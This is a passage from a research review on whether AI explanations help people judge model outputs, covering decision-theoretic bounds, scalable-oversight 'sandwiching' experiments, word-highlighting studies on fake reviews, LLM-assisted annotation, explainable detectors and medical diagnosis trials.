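An explanation may fail to help because it is bad or because there was little left to improve. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the benefit by comparing two imaginary decision-makers who reason perfectly. One knows only how common each outcome is and always takes the action with the best expected score. The other also sees all the available information about each case and knows how it relates to the outcome. The difference between their expected scores is the most that any explanation could add for someone who starts with only the base rates.

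Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated that making full use of the patient's information would raise the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score achievable from base rates alone. They took this as a sign that explanations might be worth trying.

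In the invented example above, the decision is whether to accept or reject an answer, and a correct verdict scores 1. Someone who knows only that the model is right 80% of the time should accept every answer and will score 0.80 on average. If the questions contain enough information to settle every answer, someone who reasons perfectly will score 1, so the limit on improvement is 0.20. The limit would be lower if identical inputs could have different correct answers.

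Guo and colleagues then ask how much of this information people already use. They give the perfect reasoner only the unaided person's decisions and subtract its score from the score it gets with full information. In the example, 60 of the 70 answers that the checker accepted unaided were right, and so were 20 of the 30 that the checker rejected. The perfect reasoner would therefore accept both groups. This gives the same score as using the base rate alone, so the whole 0.20 is still available.

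The last quantity is how much people's scores actually change when they get the explanation, which is 0.10 in the example. This is half the limit, but it only raises the checker's score to that of someone who accepts every answer without looking. Guo and colleagues consider an experiment poorly designed if unaided people score below that baseline, because simply telling participants the base rate could improve their performance.

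They applied the method to Bansal and colleagues' review data. The different explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01, and in nearly every case they added almost no information about the correct label beyond what people's unaided decisions already contained. Someone who had made this calculation beforehand would have predicted that the explanations would not help. Explanations had more room to help in data on fake hotel reviews, which people judge badly by themselves.

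The limit depends on the task, not the explanation. For a maze, it is the same for a random squiggle as for a highlighted route, because a perfect reasoner needs neither. We can use the limit to identify tasks in which explanations might matter, but not to find the explanation that would save a real person the work of searching. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also measure how much the perfect reasoner could learn from each one without seeing the case. A route through a maze does badly on this measure too, because nobody can tell whether it is valid without seeing the walls.

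This affects Guo and colleagues' dispute with Fok and Weld. Guo and colleagues argue that being able to verify an answer makes an explanation useful only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the truth. Explanations can help in other ways, but the highlighted routes in the maze experiments worked because people could compare them with the walls, and a measure based on the route alone does not capture that comparison.

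### Students and language models as raters

Zhu and colleagues tested how a model's explanations affect people's ability to judge its answers. They used 40 answers to competition-style maths problems, half of them right. Nineteen university students each judged eight answers with the model's written reasoning and eight without it, and never saw the same problem twice. The students had up to four minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it.

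The difference is about four judgements, too few to show that the reasoning did harm. To join the study, the students also had to pass a test in which they judged a model's solutions and located the errors. Their accuracy without explanations suggests that they could work out many of the answers themselves, so the result is weak evidence about people who cannot do the maths.

The researchers also wanted to know whether language models could replace human raters in larger experiments. They had three small models judge the same 40 answers and measured the models' agreement with the students using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

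| How the models judged | Models' accuracy | Kappa with students |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 0.065 |
| Final answer only, after brief reasoning of their own | 85.0% | 0.481 |
| Answer with explanation, immediate verdict | 84.8% | 0.501 |

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models approximate human judges when allowed to reason before judging an answer that comes without an explanation. They used the models this way in their later tests of how training and rewording affect explanations.

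These kappas are weak evidence that models and students respond to explanations in the same way. Two raters who are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If half of the answers they judged were correct and their mistakes were unrelated, the models' and students' accuracies alone would produce kappas of roughly 0.07, 0.47 and 0.43. The first two measured values are very close to these, and the third is only slightly higher. The models matched the students in skill, but there is little sign that the same wrong answers fooled both.

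A model standing in for a person who cannot do the task should also be unable to do it. The models that gave immediate verdicts come closest to this, and the explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. However, the researchers had selected the problems so that about half of these verdicts would be wrong when the answers came without explanations, so some improvement was likely on a second look. It is also unclear whether the same things persuade a language model that cannot solve a problem and a person who cannot solve it.

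### Imitating a task that the checker cannot do

All these measures require someone to know which answers are right. Experimenters therefore usually choose tasks with known answers and prevent the participants from working them out. They can hide the text that contains the answer or limit the time to read it, as Parrish and colleagues did by allowing only 90 seconds.

Researchers can also recruit people who lack the necessary knowledge. Palod and colleagues gave problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering institutes to high-school graduates, who had studied the subjects but not to that level. Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who saw answers without explanations, people who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of the answers correctly, while those who said they could not solve the problem judged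 46.7% correctly, about the same as guessing. Novices can evidently solve some of the problems, so it helps to ask them about each one.

A more ambitious design adds experts who grade the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses this design, adopted from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who take part and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts judge how well they did only at the end. The non-experts are like people supervising a model that knows more than they do, except that the experts can discover their mistakes.

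In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified this by asking multiple-choice questions and using an answer key in place of experts. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about long stories like those in Parrish and colleagues' study, with a five-minute limit. Participants could ask a chat model anything they liked.

| Share of correct answers | Examination questions | Stories |
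|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants did about ten points better than the model, so copying it could not have produced these gains. According to their notes, they checked the model's claims about the stories by asking for quotations and looking them up in the text. For the examination questions, they asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. Only looking up quotations compares the model's claims with an independent source. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, and some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Even when the participants' combined vote had the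 highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 12% of the stories and 19% of the examination questions.

The results come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did far better than the others without help, scoring 84% on the examination questions and 89% on the stories. These two people did not lack the ability that the model was supposed to supply. Excluding them follows from the design, but as the researchers acknowledge, it also makes it harder to observe cases in which the model's help fails. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone supervising a model on an unsolved problem would not get this feedback.

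Any experiment that imitates a task people cannot do has some limits. Tests with hurried readers or physics novices don't show whether a model could explain an answer that depends on ideas no person has yet grasped. A hurried reader only needs to see the right passage. A novice may lack concepts that other people have taught for generations, and the model can draw on their textbooks. Bowman and colleagues add that questions like theirs are common on the web, so the model had to some extent been trained for the task. They expect supervision to matter most where a model does something quite different from what it was trained to do.

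They hope to develop methods that work on the first attempt, without feedback, on so many different tasks that people can rely on them where there are no experts. That would mean extrapolating from problems people can grade to problems beyond human ability, and the weakest point of this extrapolation is that a model may make different kinds of mistakes on the two.

In tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews or forecasting low blood oxygen, the correct answers come from records or later events. Researchers can therefore compute all of these measures with people who really cannot do the task, without having to simulate that inability. But the inputs in such tasks often lack the information needed to determine the answer, so a poor result does not show that the explanation was bad.

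## Highlighted words in deception detection and data annotation

Researchers have tested highlighted words on detecting fake hotel reviews, which people do no better than chance, and on annotation tasks that people can do themselves.

### How a program chooses the words

A linear classifier learns a weight for every word in its vocabulary from labelled examples. It classifies a text by adding up the weights of its words. Suppose positive weights count towards "fake" and negative ones towards "genuine", and a review reads "My husband loved Chicago, but the bathroom was small." With invented weights of 1.1 for "Chicago", 0.8 for "my", −0.7 for "bathroom", −0.4 for "small" and zero for the rest, the total is 0.8, so the classifier labels the review "fake".

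A program that highlights the three words with the largest weights, ignoring their signs, would mark "Chicago", "my" and "bathroom". These words affected the prediction most, so the explanation is faithful. But the reader cannot see that "bathroom" counted against the label, or how close the total came to zero.

A neural network has no such list of weights, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, gets round this by fitting a simple model around one text. It deletes words at random to make many altered copies, runs the original model on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the results from the words that remain. The weights of this linear model are the explanation. In an invented example, the review is just "not good":

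| Words left in the copy | Model's probability that the review is favourable |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.10 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not | 0.20 |
| none | 0.50 |

On average, the probability is 0.55 lower in copies that contain "not" and 0.15 higher in copies that contain "good". If all four copies count equally, the weights are −0.55 and 0.15, and "not" gets the stronger highlight. (In practice, LIME counts copies closer to the original more heavily.) The linear model predicts 0.225 for the full review instead of 0.10. It is only an approximation, since a sum of weights cannot represent that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

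### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowd workers. They trained a linear classifier on four-fifths of the reviews and had people judge whether each of the other 320 was genuine. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews after seeing three practice reviews with the correct answers. Participants earned five cents per review, plus two cents for each correct answer.

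The main kind of explanation was a heatmap that highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue, with darker shades for larger weights. The colours did not show which label a word supported, because that would have revealed the prediction to participants who were not supposed to see it. Another version showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data.

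| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Heatmaps without the model's predicted label raised accuracy slightly above the 51.1% achieved without help. One participant said they looked for reviews with many "My's" and "I's" because a fake review in the practice examples had them. Lai and Tan suspect that the improvement might not have occurred without those examples. Highlighting "my" is little help to someone who hasn't learned what the word indicates.

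Adding a heatmap to the label raised accuracy by more than ten points, which looks like a success for highlighting. But participants who saw both followed the model in 78.7% of cases. For someone who follows an 87% accurate model that often without regard to whether it is right, the formula for trust alone gives

0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 = 0.712

The observed accuracy was only 1.3 points higher. That difference implies that participants accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. They overrode the model roughly 340 times in 1,600 judgements and were correct about 54 times, whereas overriding at random would have been correct about 44 times. These estimates come from rounded figures, but they make it unlikely that participants spotted many errors. Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every label.

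Lai and Tan also compared trust in right and wrong labels. Participants followed right labels more often in every version, but the difference was not statistically significant with the real heatmaps. Each version included only about 200 judgements of wrong labels, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Another group, who saw the label with ten randomly chosen words highlighted, followed the model in 73.4% of cases, significantly more than people who saw the label alone. Lai and Tan argue that the higher figure for real heatmaps, 78.7%, shows that people got useful information from the real weights, beyond a placebo effect. This is possible, but a rise in trust shows only that the real highlights were more persuasive. If people had used them to check the labels, they should have become better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The difference in how people treated right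 and wrong labels was significant with the random highlights but not with the real ones.

Stating the model's accuracy raised trust just as easily, even when that accuracy was low. The predictions were the same throughout, but participants told that the model was about 50% accurate, no better than chance, followed it more than participants told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered trust by about ten percent.

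### What the highlights could have told a perfect reasoner

Guo and colleagues reanalysed these data with their decision-theoretic measures. The published data did not include the explanations participants had seen, so the team regenerated these from Lai and Tan's description. They found that, compared with showing only the label, heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10, similar reviews by 0.08 and random highlights by 0.07. The 95% confidence intervals for heatmaps (0.07 to 0.13) and random highlights (0.03 to 0.10) overlap. On these estimates, random highlights gave two-thirds of the benefit of a heatmap, although they contained no information about the review.

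Guo and colleagues conclude that all three explanations reliably improved decisions. Half the reviews were fake, so someone who knew only the base rate would score 0.5. Participants who saw only the label achieved about a fifth of the improvement that full use of the reviews would allow, so by this standard explanations had a lot of room to help.

If the decision is instead whether to accept or reject the model's label, someone who accepts every label scores 0.87, so an explanation could add at most 0.13. Every group in the experiment scored below 0.87. Explanations improved decisions mainly by reducing how much participants lost by ignoring a good model.

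The reanalysis also shows that the explanations contained less information about whether a review was fake than the label they were meant to support. A perfect reasoner who saw only the heatmap or only the similar reviews, and knew how they related to the truth, would gain 40% to 50% of what the whole review offers. That implies a score of roughly 0.70 to 0.75, well below the 0.87 available from repeating the label.

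Highlights could still help someone who also sees the model's label, if they showed when to doubt it. A linear classifier is more likely to be wrong when the weights for and against its label nearly cancel out. Lai and Tan's heatmaps did not show this because they left out the signs of the weights. A confidence score would have shown it in a single number.

### Sorting books and film reviews

Schmidt and Biessmann had crowd workers sort books and judge film reviews without seeing the model's label. The highlights came from a linear classifier that was right about 86% of the time on books and 87% on films.

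Some workers saw the plain text, and others saw it with three words highlighted. The words were chosen either by LIME, using 2,500 altered copies of each text, or by covariance, a simpler method that favours words that tend to appear in texts the model gives the same label. Covariance took about a seventieth of a second per text, and LIME took three-quarters of a second.

| Highlights | Books: accuracy | Books: time | Films: accuracy | Films: time |
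|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 8.7 s | 78.0% | 8.9 s |
| LIME | 64.5% | 8.1 s | 81.7% | 7.2 s |
| Covariance | 65.9% | 8.1 s | 84.5% | 6.7 s |

Both kinds of highlights made workers faster and more accurate. Schmidt and Biessmann combined speed and accuracy in their information transfer rate, the number of bits workers' labels convey per second. With two equally common labels, a worker who guesses conveys 0 bits per text and one who is always right conveys 1. A worker who is right 78% of the time conveys about 0.24 bits, and one who is right 84.5% of the time conveys about 0.38.

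The rate, measured against the true labels for films, rose from 0.028 bits per second without highlights to 0.060 with the covariance method. Schmidt and Biessmann conclude from this that explanations can more than double productivity. Correct labels per minute rose from about 5.3 to 7.6, or 45%, which is substantial but not enough to halve the number of workers needed.

Their trust coefficient divides the rate for the model's labels by the rate for the true labels. A value above 1 means that workers' labels carry more information about the model's predictions than about the true labels. They describe the coefficient as accounting for decision time, but time cancels out because both rates are divided by the same average time. For films, the coefficient was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with the covariance method, whose highlights helped workers most but also drew them furthest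 towards the model's mistakes.

This happened even though the workers never saw a prediction. Three highlighted words of praise in a film review make the model's label easy to guess. The covariance method also selects words associated with the predicted label, so in a mixed review it tends to leave out the evidence against that label. Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from workers adopting the answers of a model that was more accurate than they were, as Lai and Tan's participants did when they saw the label.

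Random highlights raised accuracy in the hotel experiment because they made people follow a visible label that was usually right. In the book task, which showed no label, they were only a distraction and reduced the information rate by 4.5% compared with plain text.

The film workers were probably able to do the task. The reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters long, or at least about 70 words, and 8.9 seconds is enough to read about 37 words at an ordinary speed. Most workers must therefore have skimmed, although they could have read any of the reviews in under a minute. The highlights showed them where to look, which is useful to anyone in a hurry, but a person who has read the whole text and still cannot judge it needs a different kind of help.

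Without highlights, workers' accuracy on the books ranged from 40% in one category to 87% in another. This spread suggests that some workers did not know how the catalogue separated similar categories, which they could not have learned by reading more carefully. In the hardest category, covariance highlights raised accuracy from 40% to 55%, perhaps by teaching workers something about how the catalogue used its categories.

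### When the highlights make no sense

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether people trust a model less when its highlights are plainly wrong. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Wrong highlights are easier to recognize in this task than in detecting fake reviews, because everyone knows that wrinkles are a sign of age, while few people know that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review. The experiment had 1,058 participants across all its versions, and most of them saw a neural network's guess before making their own.

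Some participants also saw a coloured map of the parts of the picture that had supposedly mattered most to the guess. One group's maps came from the network that made the guesses and highlighted areas around the eyes and lines in the face. Another group's maps came from a faulty network that had learned to judge age partly from the brightness of the background. A third group's maps highlighted random patches around the edge of the photograph. Everyone saw guesses from the same good network, so only the quality of the explanation varied.

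| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and the network's own map | 8.0 |
| Guess and the faulty network's map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random patches | 8.7 |

The network's guesses made people more accurate, but none of the maps significantly changed their accuracy further. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's answers were to the network's guesses, and the maps did not significantly change that either. Introducing the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, with no explanation, gave the same average error as the best maps.

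Participants noticed some of the faults. One described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another said the network recognised faces poorly but its age estimates sounded mostly right, "so i sort of went with it". When asked how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were, participants gave the random patches an average of 4.7 out of 7 and the network's own maps 5.4.

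The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about one year in average error, so it could have missed smaller effects. The results for trust also don't rule out that random patches moved people's answers up to a year and a half further from the network's guess. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have helped participants use the maps, but they note that training had not improved results in the hotel-review task when people could also see the predictions.

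This matters for the argument that a faithful highlight can warn of a bad prediction, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. The warning works only if the person checking the prediction acts on it. Participants who ignored the patches on the wall were right to do so, since the guesses came from a good network, but they had no way of knowing that. They would have seen much the same thing if the network had been judging age from the wall.

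### Checking labels that language models propose

Annotators increasingly review a language model's labels instead of labeling from scratch. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied a system in which a language model labels each item and explains its label, a second program picks out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people relabel those items.

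The study compared people who saw only the item, people who also saw the model's label, and people who saw the label and its explanation. According to a summary by Megagon Labs, the research lab behind the project, participants who saw both label and explanation were more accurate than the other two groups at natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate. In stance detection, the task of deciding what position a text takes on an issue, the groups did not differ significantly.

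When the model was right, people were more accurate the more help they had. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference. The gain in accuracy therefore came from people accepting more right answers. This is the pattern to expect if explanations mostly increase trust, although here they did not make people accept more wrong answers than the labels alone did.

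The program that looked for errors did benefit from the explanations. It used 73 measurements of each explanation, plus measurements of the text and the label, and was better at finding wrong labels than a method based only on the model's own probabilities. The explanations apparently contained signs of error that a program could use but human readers missed.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly suggested labels influence people when they come without explanations. They had 410 crowd workers choose themes for excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions in New York about vaccines. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, both now old models. On the New York excerpts, workers averaged 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. Workers spent some of the extra time answering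 a question about how good the suggestions were, but there was no sign that suggestions saved time.

Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and adopted so many of them that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers used these labels as the correct answers for testing the language models, the models' scores went up. This is a particular danger in annotation because annotators often create the answer key that others use. If a checker accepts a model's wrong label, the mistake becomes part of that key and makes the model look more accurate.

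Many of these excerpts had several defensible labels, so the experiment gives clearer evidence that the model's suggestions influenced reviewers than that they led reviewers into error. Schroeder and colleagues cannot say how many of the adopted suggestions were wrong. For the same reason, high agreement between a reviewer and a model is weak evidence that the labels are good.

The evidence on speed is mixed. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, they took about 50% longer and agreed slightly less. The time difference is large, but the study had only two annotators, and some of the extra agreement may come from both of them following the model's suggestions.

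Whether written reasons could help depends partly on how often they are true. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 216 annotations in which language models had marked a passage, assigned it to a category and given a reason. It judged 49.5% of the annotations and 50.5% of the reasons correct. In one case, a model claimed that the data contained no wind-speed measurements when it did. A checker who has the data can refute that in seconds. Other reasons could not be checked this way, such as those that treated a subjective phrase like "long-lasting usage" as a mistake.

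*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own judgements, to avoid influencing them. An expert then reviewed the items on which the annotators and the model disagreed. The model had correctly identified some examples that the annotators had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. This method shows the expert which items to recheck without any explanation from the model. But it needs people who can do the task, and it cannot reveal mistakes that they share with the model.

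### Detectors that explain their verdicts

Deception detection now includes spotting images and text made or altered by AI, and some detectors explain their classifications in words. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams had to classify 200,000 images as real or fake and submit two explanations for each image, a detailed one for technical users and a simple one for everyone else.

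Half of a team's score came from classification and half from the explanations. The organisers compared each explanation with a reference text and used a language model to judge whether the explanation named the right objects and evidence. The winning team scored 0.94 out of 1 for classification but only 0.53 for objects and 0.42 for evidence. A correct explanation can score low if it names a real flaw that the reference text omits. Still, a detector can evidently classify an image correctly while giving doubtful reasons.

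The explanations are also easier to check when the verdict is "fake" than when it is "real". If a detector calls a photograph fake because the lettering on a sign is garbled, a user can look at the sign. Under the rules, an explanation for a real photograph was supposed to cite natural details such as coherent lighting and plausible interactions, but a good fake has these too, so a user learns little by confirming them. The contest did not test users, and Narang and colleagues leave to future work whether explanations help people verify images.

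Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, took a similar approach to text. Their detector, TELL, marks passages that suggest a human or an AI author and gives a reason for each. It can mark both kinds in the same document, so the reader may see evidence against the verdict as well as for it. In one example, the reason TELL gives is that a technical description mentions two servers but then makes one of them both the server and the client. A reader can confirm this contradiction but, as with "Chicago" in a hotel review, will find it much harder to tell what it shows about the author. People contradict themselves too, so it may not mean that an AI wrote the text.

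Creo and Ranganath compared TELL's explanations with comments by human experts on 200 documents. Five language models judged which were better on qualities such as concreteness, plausibility and whether they could be proved false, and preferred TELL's in 72.3% of comparisons. This comparison does not measure whether a reader can tell a right verdict from a wrong one. The researchers had no budget for an evaluation with people, and they warn that explanations can make users stick with a wrong answer. They also read some of the texts TELL had misjudged and in many found no specific signs of who had written them.

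At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the detector TELL catches 63.8% of AI texts. If 100 of 1,000 student essays are by AI, it will flag about 64 of those and nine of the 900 written by students. To pick out those nine, a professor needs explanations that look weaker for them than for the other flagged essays. Neither the contest organisers nor Creo and Ranganath tested whether people can see such a difference.

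## Explanations in medical diagnosis

Most users of a diagnostic model are doctors, who can make a diagnosis themselves. Their training helps them notice some of the model's mistakes and affects what they can learn from an explanation. The two medical studies that Parrish and colleagues cited in 2022 were not mainly about catching wrong predictions. Later experiments have tested more directly whether explanations help users catch them.

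### What the two early studies tested

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, trained a system called Prescience on records of about 53,000 operations. (A journal published the study in 2018.) Prescience estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall to 92% or lower, either at some point in the operation or within the next five minutes. It gives the risk as a multiple of the normal odds and shows the factors behind it. In one example, the odds are 2.4 times normal:

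0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.4 (low tidal volume) × 1.9 (high body mass index) × 1.2 (other factors) = 2.4

Tidal volume is the amount of gas the patient exhales with each breath. An anaesthetist can confirm in seconds that this patient is heavy and breathing shallowly. The explanation does not verify the forecast, though, because nobody at the operating table can confirm that the patient's weight multiplies the odds by 1.9 rather than 1.2. It is more useful for deciding what to do, since the anaesthetist cannot change the patient's weight but may be able to correct the breathing. Su-In Lee, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's news service that anaesthetists had not been satisfied with a prediction alone and wanted to know the reason for it.

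Five anaesthetists estimated the risk that a patient's oxygen would fall, using recorded operations. For about half of the operations, they also saw a risk score and an explanation from a model called Prescience. Forecasts made before the operation ranked a case in which oxygen fell above a case in which it did not 60% of the time for anaesthetists alone, 76% for anaesthetists with Prescience and 83% for Prescience alone. The anaesthetists never saw the score without the explanation, so the gain may have come entirely from the score.

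Explanations of this type have since become common in the field. Wang and colleagues' review of prediction models in anaesthesiology found that the most common method is SHAP, which assigns each of the patient's characteristics a share of the prediction. The review also found no standard framework for evaluating such explanations.

Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists, who asked what the model's designers had optimised it for and how strict its standards were. The pathologists compared this to what they know about a colleague who gives a second opinion.

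Suppose 100 of 1,000 tissue samples contain cancer, and a model tuned to miss as few cancers as possible flags 99 of them along with 180 healthy samples. Its "cancer" predictions are right only 35% of the time (99 out of 279), but its "healthy" predictions are right in 720 cases out of 721. A pathologist who knows these rates can recheck only the flagged samples, without needing an explanation of any individual prediction.

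### Written reasoning and lists of diagnoses

A language model can write out its reasoning about a scan, and a radiologist can compare that reasoning with the image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis.

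One group worked without help. The other three saw output from GPT-4 in different formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that leads to a diagnosis (a chain of thought). The ranges in the table give separate figures for cases where the model's explanation was correct and cases where it was not.

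| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no help | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses that radiologists followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain with chains of thought was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether the model is right, while a list discourages them from thinking beyond its five options. The list seemed to do harm. In three of the seven cases where its first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down, but radiologists usually chose the first.

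The evidence that reasoning exposed errors is much weaker. Judging by the percentages, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 28 of 92 judgements when they saw a chain of thought and in 34 of 120 when they saw only the diagnosis, which is nearly the same rate. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). If they had been checking the steps, the errors should have made them follow those diagnoses less often.

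A simpler reading is that the radiologists who saw chains of thought got better advice. The model was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it gave a chain of thought, 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and 13 when it gave a list. Radiologists followed about nine in ten right diagnoses, so one more right diagnosis could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points. That is more than half of the chain-of-thought group's 7.2-point advantage over the group that saw only a diagnosis. Three more right diagnoses could raise accuracy by up to 13.5 points, which is more than the chain-of-thought group's 9.7-point advantage over the group that saw lists.

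Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and found that the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with a chain of thought as with a diagnosis alone. This supports their conclusion, but the adjustment doesn't account for how hard each mistake was to spot, which may have differed between formats because the model made different mistakes in each.

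Spitzer and colleagues also analyzed separately the cases in which the correctness of the model's diagnosis and explanation was the same in all three formats. Radiologists were right on 94.0% of these cases with chains of thought, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone and 77.6% without help, and chains of thought had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis leaves out the cases in which the model's help mattered most. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and they are so high that the model must have been right on nearly all of them. The analysis therefore gives little evidence about whether explanations help radiologists catch the model's errors.

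The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it assisted. The experiment gives good reason to avoid ranked lists when a model is often wrong, but it does not show that chains of thought help doctors find a model's mistakes.

### Explanations attached to wrong advice

A model's explanation of its diagnosis from a skin image can point to something a doctor can see. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that tells melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The model searches for signs that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names each sign and outlines it on the image, so a dermatologist can check whether the outlined area does contain, for example, a grey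 pattern.

In one study, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions without help, then with a model's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnoses. Adding the explanations brought it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further gain, but raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%. With the explanations, they agreed with 67.9% of the model's wrong diagnoses, compared with 63% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

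The explanations may not have helped more partly because dermatologists often cite different signs for the same lesion. On a scale from 0 (no signs in common) to 1 (all the same), the average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the model. So a dermatologist who would not have named the outlined sign has little reason to conclude that the model is wrong.

A clinician choosing an antidepressant has even less to check. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose drugs for invented patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The machine-learning recommendations were simulated, and a third were wrong.

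Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it, although the recommendations themselves scored 0.667. They ignored most of the good advice, but their average fell to 0.298 when a wrong recommendation came without an explanation and to 0.262 when it came with four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. Only the second score was significantly below the score without advice. The two scores did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment shows that feature explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but not that the explanations made the advice more harmful.

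One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. A prescriber can reject it by remembering that the drug is a poor choice for such patients, but a list of features that favoured the drug may not remind them of this. Another kind of explanation gave rules of thumb, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients who cannot sleep. Prescribers can compare such rules with their training, but clinicians who saw them alongside wrong advice scored 0.327, which was not significantly better than with the other explanations.

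A faithful explanation could still help by revealing that a model relies on the wrong evidence, as in Fok and Weld's example of a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using models they had deliberately biased. Hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to the medical news site MDedge, 226 clinicians saw the models' predictions with explanations and 231 without. The explanations highlighted parts of an image.

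Clinicians' accuracy increased by 4.4% when they had the predictions and explanations of an unbiased model, but declined seriously with biased models. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce such harm, although nobody had established that they did.

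These clinicians presumably knew that weak bones are not a sign of pneumonia, but they may not have understood that the highlighting referred to the bones. Chanda and colleagues describe this as a general problem with highlighted images, which show the doctor which area mattered but not why. A doctor who finds a real sign of disease in that area will tend to assume that the model used it. This mistake is easy to make with a chest X-ray because the ribs lie across the lungs.

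### Readers without medical training

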